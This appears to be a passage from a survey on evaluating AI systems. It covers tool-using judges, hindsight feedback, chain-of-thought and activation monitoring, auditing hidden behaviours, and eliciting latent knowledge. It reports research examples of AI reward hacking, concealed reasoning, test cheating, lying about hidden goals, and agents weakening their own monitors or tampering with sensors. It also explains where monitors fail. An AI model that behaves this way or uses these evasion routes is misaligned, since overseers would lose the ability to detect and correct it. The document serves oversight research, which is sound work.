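Many developers now use a language model as the evaluator, or judge. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of evidence that a judge can lack when it reads only the text it is given. The text may not record the state of the outside world, such as the contents of a database after an agent has changed it. The verdict may also depend on a fact the judge does not know, such as the current recommended dose of a drug. The survey covers judges that use tools to gather evidence before they decide.

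Some tools, such as a calculator, only process information the judge already has. They can help a judge that would otherwise get the calculation wrong, but they cannot lower the error floor. A database query may lower the floor because it adds outside information.

The same tool can add computation or information. If the judge has a self-contained program and its input, running the program adds only computation, because the program and input determine the output. Running it on the user's own machine can also reveal a missing library or a wrong setting, which is information. A web search adds information if it finds a fact the judge has never encountered, but otherwise it may only remind the judge of something from its training. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), an earlier survey, sorts tools by whether they collect evidence or verify correctness. This is a different distinction, because it counts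 running code as collecting evidence. The difference between computation and information matters for planning, because a more capable judge may no longer need a tool that only computes, but it will still need any information it lacks.

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) gave judges both kinds of tool. Their system first decides whether a web search, a code interpreter or a mathematics checker would help with a pair of responses. It then runs the tools it chose and uses their results to pick the better response. If no tool seems useful, it uses an ordinary judge. The table shows how often the judges chose the right response, where guessing would give 50%.

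| Task | Ordinary judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual texts | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual texts | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Competition programming | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 31% | 71% |
| Competition programming | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 38% | 72% |

For the factual texts, the researchers planted errors in one text of each pair, and the tool checked individual claims against web searches. Adding search to the simple prompt improved accuracy by 18 percentage points, but a better prompt without search improved it by 15, so most of the improvement did not need new information. Human annotators without specialist knowledge chose correctly 77% of the time when they did not declare a tie.

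Programming improved most, although the judges already had the complete programs and lacked only the results of running them. Part of the gain came from removing a bias toward the wrong programs, which were GPT-4's own failed attempts. Judges without tools preferred these to the correct solutions and so scored below 50%.

The results for mathematics were mixed. Findeis and colleagues took 116 school-level problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve and asked the judges to choose between its wrong answer and the right one. Accuracy stayed around 56%, and the detailed prompt without tools beat every version with tools. On a second set of problems, the tools did better than that prompt. Checking arithmetic helps little if the solution misinterprets the question, and a judge that misreads the question may also write the wrong check.

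Tools can also make judges less accurate. On simple programming tasks, where GPT-4-class judges already scored above 97%, running the code reduced accuracy by up to 9%, possibly because the tools introduced errors. Findeis and colleagues examined 30 mistakes by their system. In nine, the system picked the wrong tool, and in 18 the judge was wrong both with and without tools.

Later work trains judges to use their tools. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach a judge to write code, run it and revise its reasoning based on the result. A small version that learned entirely from its own attempts did 1.2% better than one that first learned from examples of tool use by another model. But in a comparison by You and colleagues, five tool-using or multi-step judges showed uneven gains across three benchmarks.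 These benchmarks mostly measure which response people prefer, so they may be a poor test of how well a judge finds missing evidence.

### Showing the judge the right answer

The most direct help for a judge is a reference answer. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested how many of these a judge needs. They trained a small model on school mathematics by having a judge read each solution and give a probability p that the answer was correct. The model's reward was log p, and it was never told whether its answers were right. In the main experiment, the same model wrote and judged the solutions. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the reward came from the true answers.

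When training continued, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion, and the judge accepted them. Using four different models as judges did not prevent the collapse, because the trained model found phrases that worked on most of them.

Rentschler and Roberts then showed the judge the true answer for a small share of the problems. Accuracy remained stable with 10% of the answers and declined only slightly with 1%. They suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's idea of what is correct. The reward formula may also explain the result. Suppose a judge without the answer gives an empty assurance a probability of 99% and a judge with the answer gives it 0.1%, while both give a correct solution 95%.

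| Share of problems with a reference answer | Average reward for an empty assurance | Average reward for a correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| 1% | −0.08 | −0.05 |
| 10% | −0.70 | −0.05 |

Even rare checks can remove the incentive to bluff, because the logarithm makes the penalty for a confident rejection so large. This works only if the model cannot tell which problems the judge will check. If references existed only for easy problems, for example, the model could learn to bluff on the hard ones.

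A reference answer to a school mathematics problem saves the judge a calculation. A biopsy result would also save work for a judge assessing a medical scan, and it would add information that the scan lacks.

### Feedback after the outcome

Some facts appear only after the evaluator would normally give a rating. Hindsight feedback delays the rating until the evaluator has seen the outcome. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this feedback can improve training even if the outcome is only simulated.

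Consider a shopper who needs a television with 8K resolution. In the study's scoring system, buying nothing is worth 0 and buying a television without 8K is worth −1. Buying one with 8K is worth the lowest price of any suitable model divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable model is worth 1. A shopper who believes with probability b that the cheapest candidate has 8K therefore expects the purchase to be worth

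b × 1 + (1 − b) × (−1) = 2b − 1.

If the real probability is 20%, the purchase is worth −0.6 on average. But if a sales assistant convinces the shopper that the probability is 90%, the purchase looks worth 0.8. A rating at the end of the conversation depends on this belief, so training on such ratings rewards the exaggeration.

Now suppose that a simulator decides whether the television has 8K, and the evaluator rates the purchase only after seeing the result. If the simulator gives the television a 30% chance of having 8K, the purchase scores 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 on average. This score is not quite right, but nothing the assistant says about the television can change it, provided the simulator has no access to the conversation. The assistant can still influence what the shopper buys, but exaggerating no longer makes a bad purchase look good to the evaluator.

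Liang and colleagues trained assistants for shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice. A larger language model played the customer, simulated the outcomes and gave the ratings. In one shopping experiment, training on immediate ratings brought customer satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the true value of the customers' decisions fell to −0.71. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction was 0.41 and the true value was 0.18. The shopping assistant trained with hindsight also did better on general tests for made-up facts, although it was trained only on shopping.

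They then tested two shopping assistants on 200 people, 100 for each assistant. Each participant had a requirement to meet, asked about the products and decided whether to buy. Participants rated the assistant, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and this choice was the measure of regret.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Hindsight training |
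|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two assistants received nearly the same immediate ratings, so a developer who collected only those would have had little reason to prefer the better one. This is strong evidence that hindsight improves evaluation, but the setting was favourable. Participants were shopping to meet a set requirement, the outcome was a single clear fact, and they learned it within minutes.

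### Slow, irreversible and wrongly simulated outcomes

Many outcomes take longer. Liang and colleagues prove a bound on how much an evaluator can miss by looking only N steps ahead. Let γ, between 0 and 1, be the weight of each step relative to the one before, and let R be the difference between the best and worst possible reward in one step. The estimated difference in value between two policies is then off by at most

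γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ).

With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. With γ = 0.99, which gives the distant future more weight, the bound is still about 60 after 50 steps and takes roughly 750 steps to reach 0.05. Waiting for the real outcome of a data science course might take years of a student's career, and by then the assistant would be obsolete. A simulation avoids the wait but has to predict the whole period. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for long processes with many stages.

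The simulator can also be wrong. In the shopping experiment, replacing the large simulator with the assistant's own, much smaller model reduced the true value of customers' decisions from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate ratings. But this is an easy test, because checking whether a television meets a stated requirement is easy to simulate.

Keeping the simulator from seeing the conversation removes the reward for exaggerating, but the assistant can still be rewarded for recommending products that the simulator overrates. Suppose television A has a 20% chance of meeting the requirement, but the simulator estimates 60%, while television B has a 50% chance, which the simulator estimates correctly. Training then scores A at 0.2 and B at 0, so the assistant learns to recommend A, although A's score should be −0.6. The more products the assistant can choose from, the more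 likely it is to find one that the simulator greatly overrates. Comparing a sample of simulated outcomes with real ones would help to find such errors, much as occasional reference answers help to find a judge's errors.

That comparison is hardest when outcomes are irreversible. A shopper can return a television, but hindsight about an unnecessary operation or a deleted archive helps only the next patient or user. Simulation is most attractive in these cases because nobody has to suffer the consequences, which is one reason Liang and colleagues give for using it. But the worst outcomes are often rare, so there may be few real cases to check the simulator against. A real outcome also shows only what followed from the choice somebody made. In the study with 200 participants, those who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating, so they never learned whether they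 had passed up a suitable product.

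## Letting evaluators read a model's reasoning and internals

The assistant in the installation example has already seen the error message that it keeps out of the log. An evaluator who could read the assistant's notes to itself, or the numbers it computed while it worked, might learn of the failure without running a test program or waiting for the next update. The table lists the levels of access in order, and an evaluator at one level usually has the earlier ones too.

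| Level of access | What the evaluator reads | What it could reveal about a hidden failure |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | The final answer or report | Nothing, if the report omits the failure |
| Actions | Every command and its result | The command that kept errors out of the log |
| Chain of thought | The text in which the model reasons before it acts | A remark that the log will look clean |
| Activations | The numbers the network computes while it processes the text | A pattern that tends to accompany false statements |
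| Weights | The fixed numbers that training produced | How the model would behave in other installations |

The last two levels are called white-box access. Anyone with the weights and the complete text can recreate the activations by rerunning the model on that text. However, even the weights have formal limits as evidence of what a model will do.

This access closes a gap when the model represents a fact that its output omits, but it cannot supply a fact the model never had. In the clinic, two patients with identical scans produce identical activations, so inspecting the model cannot reveal which of them has cancer, and the 20% error floor remains. Inspection could still show whether the model based its verdict on the shadow or on a label in the corner of the image, which evaluators may not be able to determine from the scan and the verdict alone.

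### What the chain of thought adds

In December 2025, OpenAI published a broad comparison of what an evaluator can detect with and without the chain of thought. The evaluator was itself a language model, usually GPT-5 Thinking, in the role of a monitor that reads the record of another model's work. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, gave the monitor the model's actions and final answer, or only its chain of thought, or everything. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of the work, counts 13 evaluations with 24 environments, of three kinds:

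- In intervention tests, the researchers change the input, for instance by adding a patient's own diagnosis to a medical case. The monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the answer.
- In process tests, a mathematics or physics problem has only a few known routes to the answer, and the monitor has to find one of them in the record.
- In outcome tests, the result shows what the model did. If a coding task is impossible and the tests still pass, the model must have tampered with something.

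The score multiplies the share of true cases that the monitor flags by the share of other cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest runs scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Flipping a coin scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores 0.

The intervention tests are lenient. Suppose a model guesses among four answers when it has no hint, but with a hint, it follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses. It then gives the hinted answer in 85% of cases, and the hint caused 80/85, or 94%, of those answers. The researchers can observe only the rise from 25% to 85%, which implies that the hint caused at least 60/85, or 71%, of them. A monitor that flags 71% of the hinted answers therefore gets the maximum score for detection.

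Monitors that saw only actions and answers had middling scores, while those that saw only the chain of thought did far better at every level of reasoning effort. Monitors with the whole record generally did best. Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, put the overall score in this work at roughly 0.7 to 0.8. Longer chains of thought were easier to monitor. Letting a weak monitor think for longer helped more when it could read the chain of thought, as one would expect if the actions alone often omit the relevant fact.

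Guan and colleagues also asked the models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done something "sketchy". This improved detection more when the monitor could read the reasoning behind the reply than when it saw only the reply. The models were therefore writing facts in their reasoning that they did not report to the user, and evaluators who can read the reasoning can find those facts.

The chain of thought was less reliable when misbehaviour required no reasoning. In tasks with broken tools, a model could misbehave just by claiming that it had finished, and some chains of thought contained no sign of the lie. All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may have been better at interpreting the reasoning of other OpenAI models.

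### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) measured how much of a model's reasoning appears in its answer. Twelve open models answered 498 questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 responses, the model gave the wrong answer the hint suggested. Young searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words related to the hint.

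| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of the 10,506 cases |
|---|---|
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| Nowhere | 11.8% |

An evaluator who read only the answers would have found a mention of the hint in 33% of cases. Reading the reasoning too would have raised this to 88%, so the answers alone missed 63% of the cases in which the model mentioned the hint. The share of cases with a mention only in the reasoning ranged from 19.6% to 94.7%, depending on the model. None of the 819 answers from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, mentioned the hint, while 93% of its chains of thought did.

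These figures are rough. A keyword such as "pattern" or "source" can appear in a long chain of thought by coincidence, and a model can refer to a hint without using any keyword. Young also counted every wrong answer that matched the hint as a case of influence, though a model might sometimes have made the same mistake without the hint, so some of the 11.8% may involve no hidden influence.

Duzan and Stickland tested whether detecting an influence on a model depends on how the influence reaches it. In one task, a model chooses between two airlines. In the implicit version, the user mentions in passing that one airline has been criticised for its labour practices. In the explicit version, the user tells the model to act on this fact and to conceal that it did so. A monitor based on GPT-5 read the chain of thought and was given the exact influence to look for. The table shows how often the monitor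 detected an influence that had changed the result, across seven models.

| Task | Detected when explicit | Fall when implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices between two options | 62% | 46 points |
| Ratings of essays, job candidates, patients and creative writing | 68% | 11 points |
| Hard questions, with a hint in the position of earlier correct answers | 60% | 41 points |
| Choice of a software library | 94% | 1 point |

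Telling the models to conceal something made it easier to detect, because they tended to discuss the instruction in their reasoning. Tests that instruct a model to misbehave may therefore overstate how well monitoring works without such an instruction. The implicit versions of the first and third tasks scored only 0.16 and 0.18 by OpenAI's method.

Well-meant instructions from developers made implicit influences harder to detect. When the system prompt told models to base everyday choices on practical factors such as price and timing, detection fell from 16% to 5%, yet the models switched their choices almost as often. In the rating task, a similar instruction lowered detection from 57% to 25%. In some of these cases, the model wrote about the irrelevant detail, dismissed it, and changed its rating anyway, but the monitor accepted the dismissal.

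Detection improves when a model cannot act on an influence without working through it in writing. Duzan and Stickland replaced the remark about the airline with a chain of facts scattered through the prompt. The airline operates under another company's licence, that company hires a contractor, and the contractor paid a fine for withholding overtime pay. On the items they could rewrite this way, detection rose from 12% to 51%. Most models had to write out the steps once the chain reached six links, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 did not have to until it reached 15. If stronger models can reason further without writing, their chains of thought may reveal less.

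### Training the reasoning to stay informative

Training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can make the reasoning less informative. Training it to reason briefly can have the same effect, because the model may be able to reach its answer with a chain of thought too short for a monitor to follow.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried to reverse such losses without choosing in advance what a monitor should look for. The model makes several attempts z₁, …, zₙ at reasoning about the same prompt x, each followed by an output. The reward for reasoning zᵢ with output oᵢ is

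log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log[(1/n) Σₖ p(oᵢ | x, zₖ)],

divided by the length of the output. It is high if the output was likely after this reasoning and unlikely after the others. With four attempts, an output that has a probability of 80% after its own reasoning and 10%, 5% and 5% after the others has an average probability of 25%, so its reward before the division is log(0.8/0.25) = 1.16. If all four chains of thought are filler, the output is equally likely after each and the reward is 0. A second term penalizes changes in which outputs follow from a given chain of thought, to discourage the model from inventing a private code.

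They first trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason briefly, which lowered the readability of its reasoning on science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 on a scale of 0 to 4. Their method recovered 56% of this loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. It recovered only 24% of the loss on competition mathematics.

A harder experiment used a coding model that had learned to cheat on tests without revealing this in its reasoning. A monitor caught 1.4% of its cheating before the new training and 37.4% afterwards, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. The model also cheated less often, in 26.6% of solutions, down from 86.3%, but the monitor still missed most of the cheating that remained. Without the penalty, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheating but raised false alarms on 20.1% of honest solutions.

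### Probes and activation oracles

Activations offer a way to detect what a model leaves out of its reasoning, but they need a reader. The simplest is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. At a given layer of the network and position in the text, the activations form a long list of numbers h. A linear probe computes

σ(w·h + b),

where σ is the same function as in the model of human choice, and turns any number into a probability. Researchers fit w and b to labelled examples, such as true and false statements, and leave the model itself unchanged. Probes began as a way to find out what information a layer contains. As *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains, researchers have since turned them into safety monitors, which are cheap because they reuse numbers that the model computes anyway. But a probe answers only the question behind its training labels,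 and if evaluators supplied those labels, it may learn to predict what evaluators would believe.

An activation oracle is a language model that answers open questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs from copies of the models they wanted to study:

1. The model under study processes a prompt, and the researchers record its activations v at one layer.
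2. The oracle receives a separate prompt with placeholder symbols and a question, such as "What is the secret word?".
3. At each placeholder, the researchers add a recorded activation to the oracle's own activation h, rescaled to the same length: h + ‖h‖·v/‖v‖.
4. The oracle answers in words.

The oracles were trained on about a million examples with known answers, including questions about hidden instructions and about the text before or after the recorded activations. In one test, the model under study hints at a secret word but never writes it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. In another test, it recovered secret instructions in 59% of cases, compared with 52%. On two of three such tests, the oracles did at least as well as the best methods that only converse with the model.

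An auditor also has to know when to trust an oracle's answer. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles that identified the secret word in 17% to 65% of cases. Asking an oracle for its confidence gave no useful signal, and one reported 100% for both a right and a wrong answer. The most reliable method was to have the oracle score each word on a list of 20 candidates, but the auditor must already know the possible answers to use it. Without a list, the auditor can sample 20 answers and see how often they agree. Accuracy also depended on which layer the activations came from. For one model, it was 6% with activations from halfway through the network and 41% with activations from three quarters of the way through.

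### Having access and being able to use it

In principle, a model's internals are at least as informative as its outputs, because the model computes the probabilities of its next word from its activations. As with any added observation, an ideal evaluator who has the activations as well as the text can never do worse than one who has only the text.

In an earlier paper, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, prove a version of this for the chain of thought. Let X be the prompt, Z the chain of thought, and Y the property that the monitor has to predict, such as whether the output will cheat. If δ is the accuracy that an ideal monitor gains from reading Z as well as X, then

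0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2·I(Y; Z | X)).

Here I(Y; Z | X) is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much Z reveals about Y beyond what X reveals. If it is 0.005, reading the chain of thought can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. If it is zero, reading the chain of thought cannot make even an ideal monitor more accurate.

According to Anwar and colleagues, real monitors fall short of the ideal because of two errors. A monitor may misunderstand what the reasoning implies about the model's next action, which they call the information gap. Despite its name, this error comes from how the monitor interprets the evidence, not from a lack of evidence. The monitor may also foresee the action but misjudge whether it counts as cheating, which they call elicitation error. If ε is the sum of the two errors, measured in the same units as mutual information, the monitor's accuracy is within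 √(2ε) of the ideal.

The argument for reading a model's internals holds for an evaluator that interprets them perfectly, but activations are harder to interpret than text. A language model already understands a chain of thought in English, whereas it has to learn what another model's activations mean and can learn this incorrectly.

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, show that an oracle can have access to information and still fail to use it. They trained models to give hints about a secret word without naming it, and then trained oracles on the activations of different models. An oracle trained on the original model, which had no secret, named the word in 94% of tests. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret word did so in 71%, and those trained on a model with the same secret word in only 35%. Probes could still find the word inside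 the failing oracles, so the information had reached them, but they had learned not to report it.

In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit From Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) asked whether a monitor needs the activations from the run that produced the behaviour. In their main task, a user suggested an answer, and a model then judged, without a chain of thought, whether an anecdote's author was in the wrong. The monitor had to tell whether the model would have answered differently without the suggestion. Each monitor was a small trained addition to that model, which switched on after the answer and could use everything the model had computed up to then.

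The researchers trained other monitors on altered versions of the same conversations to predict what had happened in the originals. They measured AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

| What the model processed before the monitor switched on | AUROC across four models |
|---|---|
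| A paraphrase of the conversation | 0.87 to 0.91 |
| The exact text, packed into a single message | 0.95 to 0.97 |
| The exact conversation, with an extra system prompt | 0.95 to 0.97 |
| The original conversation | 0.96 to 0.98 |

The original computation was always best, but its AUROC was at most 0.014 higher than the strongest control's. Out of 1,000 pairs of a positive and a negative case, the monitor would rank at most 14 more correctly. The controls also used activations, so the result shows that running the same model on nearly the same text recovers almost all of the performance, but leaves open whether an outside reader could do as well from text. Training the reader made a much larger difference, since AUROC was only 0.64 to 0.80 when the researchers asked the models the question without training a monitor.

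*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) compares activations with other evidence more directly, in a study of how sensitive a language model is to shortcuts in physics problems. Adding activations to the other predictors raised AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772. The study had only 135 groups of problems, and the interval for this gain ran from −0.001 to 0.137, so the true gain could be substantial or nothing.

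### What an investigator makes of the evidence

In these experiments, the researchers had already chosen the question. An auditor who suspects that something is wrong with a model also has to work out what to ask. To study this, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests or scepticism about AI regulation. They instilled each behaviour in some models through example conversations and in others through documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess.

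An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right. It could always chat with the model, and the table shows its results when it had one additional tool. The last three tools use another model to write many varied prompts.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
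| None | 35.5% |
| Activations shifted towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated audit | 30.9% |
| Starting the model's replies for it, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with varied prompts | 58.0% |

White-box tools helped mainly with the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On these models, the success rate averaged 46.9% across five such tools, compared with 40.2% without them. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the success rate by an average of nearly four percentage points.

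Tools often produced useful evidence that did not help the agent. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. For example, it never had the model continue plain text in two thirds of the runs where that tool was available, and the tool helped only when another model supplied the prompts. Other tools produced distracting noise. Models whose activations were shifted towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent pursued these false leads instead of continuing its own search.

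In other runs, the agent had good evidence but did not understand it. One hidden behaviour was writing code that works only for the test cases. A white-box tool that breaks activations into recognizable features found a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and coding. The agent could also misread evidence in plain language. For a model that became more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, the audit summaries described the enthusiasm directly, but the agent mistook it for a tendency to flatter.

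A better investigator might use more of this evidence, so the tools' ranking by success rate could change. The hidden behaviours also came from narrow training, so they may leave clearer traces in activations than faults that emerge on their own.

### Where activations did add something

Reading activations is most useful when the transcript cannot contain the answer. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) studied two models that both deny having a certain hidden goal. Only one was trained to have the goal, so its denial is a lie and the other model's is true. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, and a monitor given only the text cannot tell them apart. A probe on the models' activations separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold fixed in advance, it caught 94% of the lies and falsely flagged 3% of the true denials.

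The probe was trained on 163,016 other transcripts, so it had not simply learned to recognize these two models. Half of those transcripts contained a statement that contradicted the preceding text or a well-known fact. Earlier probes had failed in the same setting. Hollinsworth and colleagues succeeded with more varied training data and a probe that reads many layers and positions together, which suggests that the earlier failures were at least partly due to how those probes were built or trained.

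They also tested probes on agents that carried out hidden side tasks while doing ordinary computer work. After each step, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". On two sets of tasks, the probes reached 0.987 and 0.980, while the best monitors that read only the actions reached 0.977 and 0.976.

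These gains are small, but the probes also take orders of magnitude less compute to run. However, the comparison favours the probes, because the text monitors were not given the agent's reasoning or system prompt, while the probes used the activations of an agent that had been instructed to pursue the side task. The main comparison also leaves out some strong commercial monitors, such as Claude Opus 5.5, because they blocked too many of the requests.

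Activations can also help before a model has written anything. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tested several methods on predicting features of a reply from the user's prompt alone, such as whether a model would begin a joke directly or with a greeting. Activation oracles did best. Oldfield and colleagues found that the original computation often gave a larger advantage when paraphrasing a conversation changed whether the suggestion made a difference. The behaviour then depends on details of the wording, which a rerun on similar text can lose.

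Probes are harder to verify on models that have no deliberately planted secret. Some open models make false statements about politically sensitive topics when a prompt puts them under pressure. To find out what such a model believes, Hollinsworth and colleagues remove the pressure and ask again. If the model then gives the opposite answer, they count the first answer as a lie. Their probes detected these lies too, but researchers can label lies this way only when they can identify the pressure and remove it.

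## Adding sensors and keeping them trustworthy

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand trained with human feedback on pairs of video clips. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping the object.

The camera gave little sense of depth, so a hand in front of the object looked the same as a hand around it. A second camera at the side would have shown the gap between the hand and the object. The evaluators would then have rejected attempts that only placed the hand in front, and training would have stopped rewarding them. Neither camera would have shown whether the fingers gripped the object or only touched it. That would have required a force sensor or an attempt to lift the object. OpenAI kept the single camera and added thick white lines that made depth easier to judge.

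The hand only found a position where a working camera gave a misleading picture. A system that can also cover the camera or edit its recordings may be able to make added sensors useless.

### Redundancy and shared failures

Suppose each of five sensors misses a problem with probability 0.1. If they fail independently, they all miss it with probability 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. If every miss has the same cause, such as a power cut that stops all five, they all miss it with probability 0.1, which is no better than using one sensor.

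Most installations fall somewhere between these extremes. Let c be the probability that a shared cause blinds every sensor, and let q be the probability that a sensor misses the problem on its own when there is no shared cause. All n sensors then miss it with probability

c + (1 − c)qⁿ.

With c = 0.01 and q = 0.091, a single sensor still misses 10% of problems.

| Number of sensors | All miss, independent failures | All miss, 1% shared cause | All miss, fully shared failures |
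|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.0% | 10% |

The 1% shared cause accounts for only a tenth of each sensor's misses, but it makes a joint miss by five sensors about 1,000 times as likely. Testing each sensor separately would not reveal the shared cause, because each sensor misses 10% of problems in all three columns. A sixth camera on the same power supply would add almost nothing, but a scale with its own battery might help a lot.

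Optimizing against the sensor readings makes shared failures more likely. Suppose a system considers 10,000 plans, of which 10 really work, and picks at random among those that all five sensors would report as successes. If the sensors fail independently, the expected number of bad plans that pass all five is 0.1, so the system picks a bad plan about 1% of the time. With the 1% shared cause, about 100 bad plans pass, and the system picks one of them 91% of the time. This can happen even if no plan is designed to deceive, because the search discards bad plans that pass only some of the sensors and keeps those that pass them all.

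Training then rewards the plans that got past the sensors, so they become more common. If a system can act on its sensors, a single action, such as editing the file that stores the readings, may also be easier than defeating five sensors separately. Tampering can start from an ordinary task. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports OpenAI's account of two agents that took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the systems monitoring them.

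Reward models show the same pattern. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, combined the scores of several reward models so that a language model could not exploit the errors of just one. The combination worked better than a single reward model, especially when its members were pretrained separately, not just fine-tuned separately. But some exploits still worked because all the members made similar errors.

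*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) connects this result to optimization by isolating the part of the judges' errors that shifts their average score. If one judge overrates an answer by 3 points and another underrates it by 3, the average is correct and the disagreement is a warning. If both overrate it by 3, the average is 3 points too high and there is no disagreement to reveal the error. A search for high average scores will tend to find answers that both judges overrate.

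### The vault and its two reporters

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge* for the Alignment Research Center, a group that works on AI safety theory. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictor takes the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. The system searches many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate best.

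Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people have to rely on the video. If a plan stops the thief, the video shows the diamond on its pedestal. The video looks the same if the diamond is gone but the plan has let the thief leave a fake in its place, or has put a screen with a picture of the diamond in front of the camera.

Christiano and colleagues consider many independent sensors a sensible precaution but do not want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable system might defeat them all. An owner who must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI is also in an unstable position. Human inspectors are sensors too, and in the worst case the system could incapacitate them and write their reports itself.

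The alternative is to get the information from the predictor. If it correctly predicts a picture of the diamond because a screen will cover the camera, it must represent the screen in some way. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training a reporter, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?". People supply the training answers for situations simple enough that they can be sure what happened.

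Two very different reporters could fit those answers:

- The **direct translator** translates what the predictor has worked out about the world into human terms.
- The **human simulator** works out what a person who saw the video and the actions would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

As before, T(s) is the right answer and O(s) is the person's observation. Let H be the rule by which the person draws a conclusion from that observation. The direct translator outputs T(s) if the predictor represents the situation correctly, and the human simulator outputs H(O(s)). Since people are right about every training example, H(O(s)) = T(s) on all of them, and both reporters have the same training loss. Their answers differ only when tampering fools people, which is when the owner most needs the truth.

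Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator over the direct translator. If people mislabel 5 of 1,000 examples, a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while a perfect direct translator matches 995.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove related results in a formal model. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every system that performs optimally under that feedback simulates the evaluator. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator, though the proof does not establish how likely this is. This second result also assumes that the training method does not favour one system over another when they behave equally well, so it may not apply to a method that favours honest systems because of their internal structure.

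### Why another camera may not separate them

Suppose the owner installs a second camera and shows both pictures to the people who label the training data.

| What happened | Is the diamond there? | Answer from a person with camera 1 | Answer from a person with both cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Theft in plain view | No | No | No |
| Theft with a screen in front of camera 1 | No | Yes | No |
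| Theft with screens in front of both cameras | No | Yes | Yes |

Examples of the third kind now get the right label, which rules out a reporter that simulates a person with only camera 1. But a reporter that simulates a person with both cameras still gives the right answer in the first three cases. Examples of the fourth kind would not help, because the labellers would mislabel them too. However many sensors the owner adds, a reporter that simulates a person who sees all of them fits every label that person gives.

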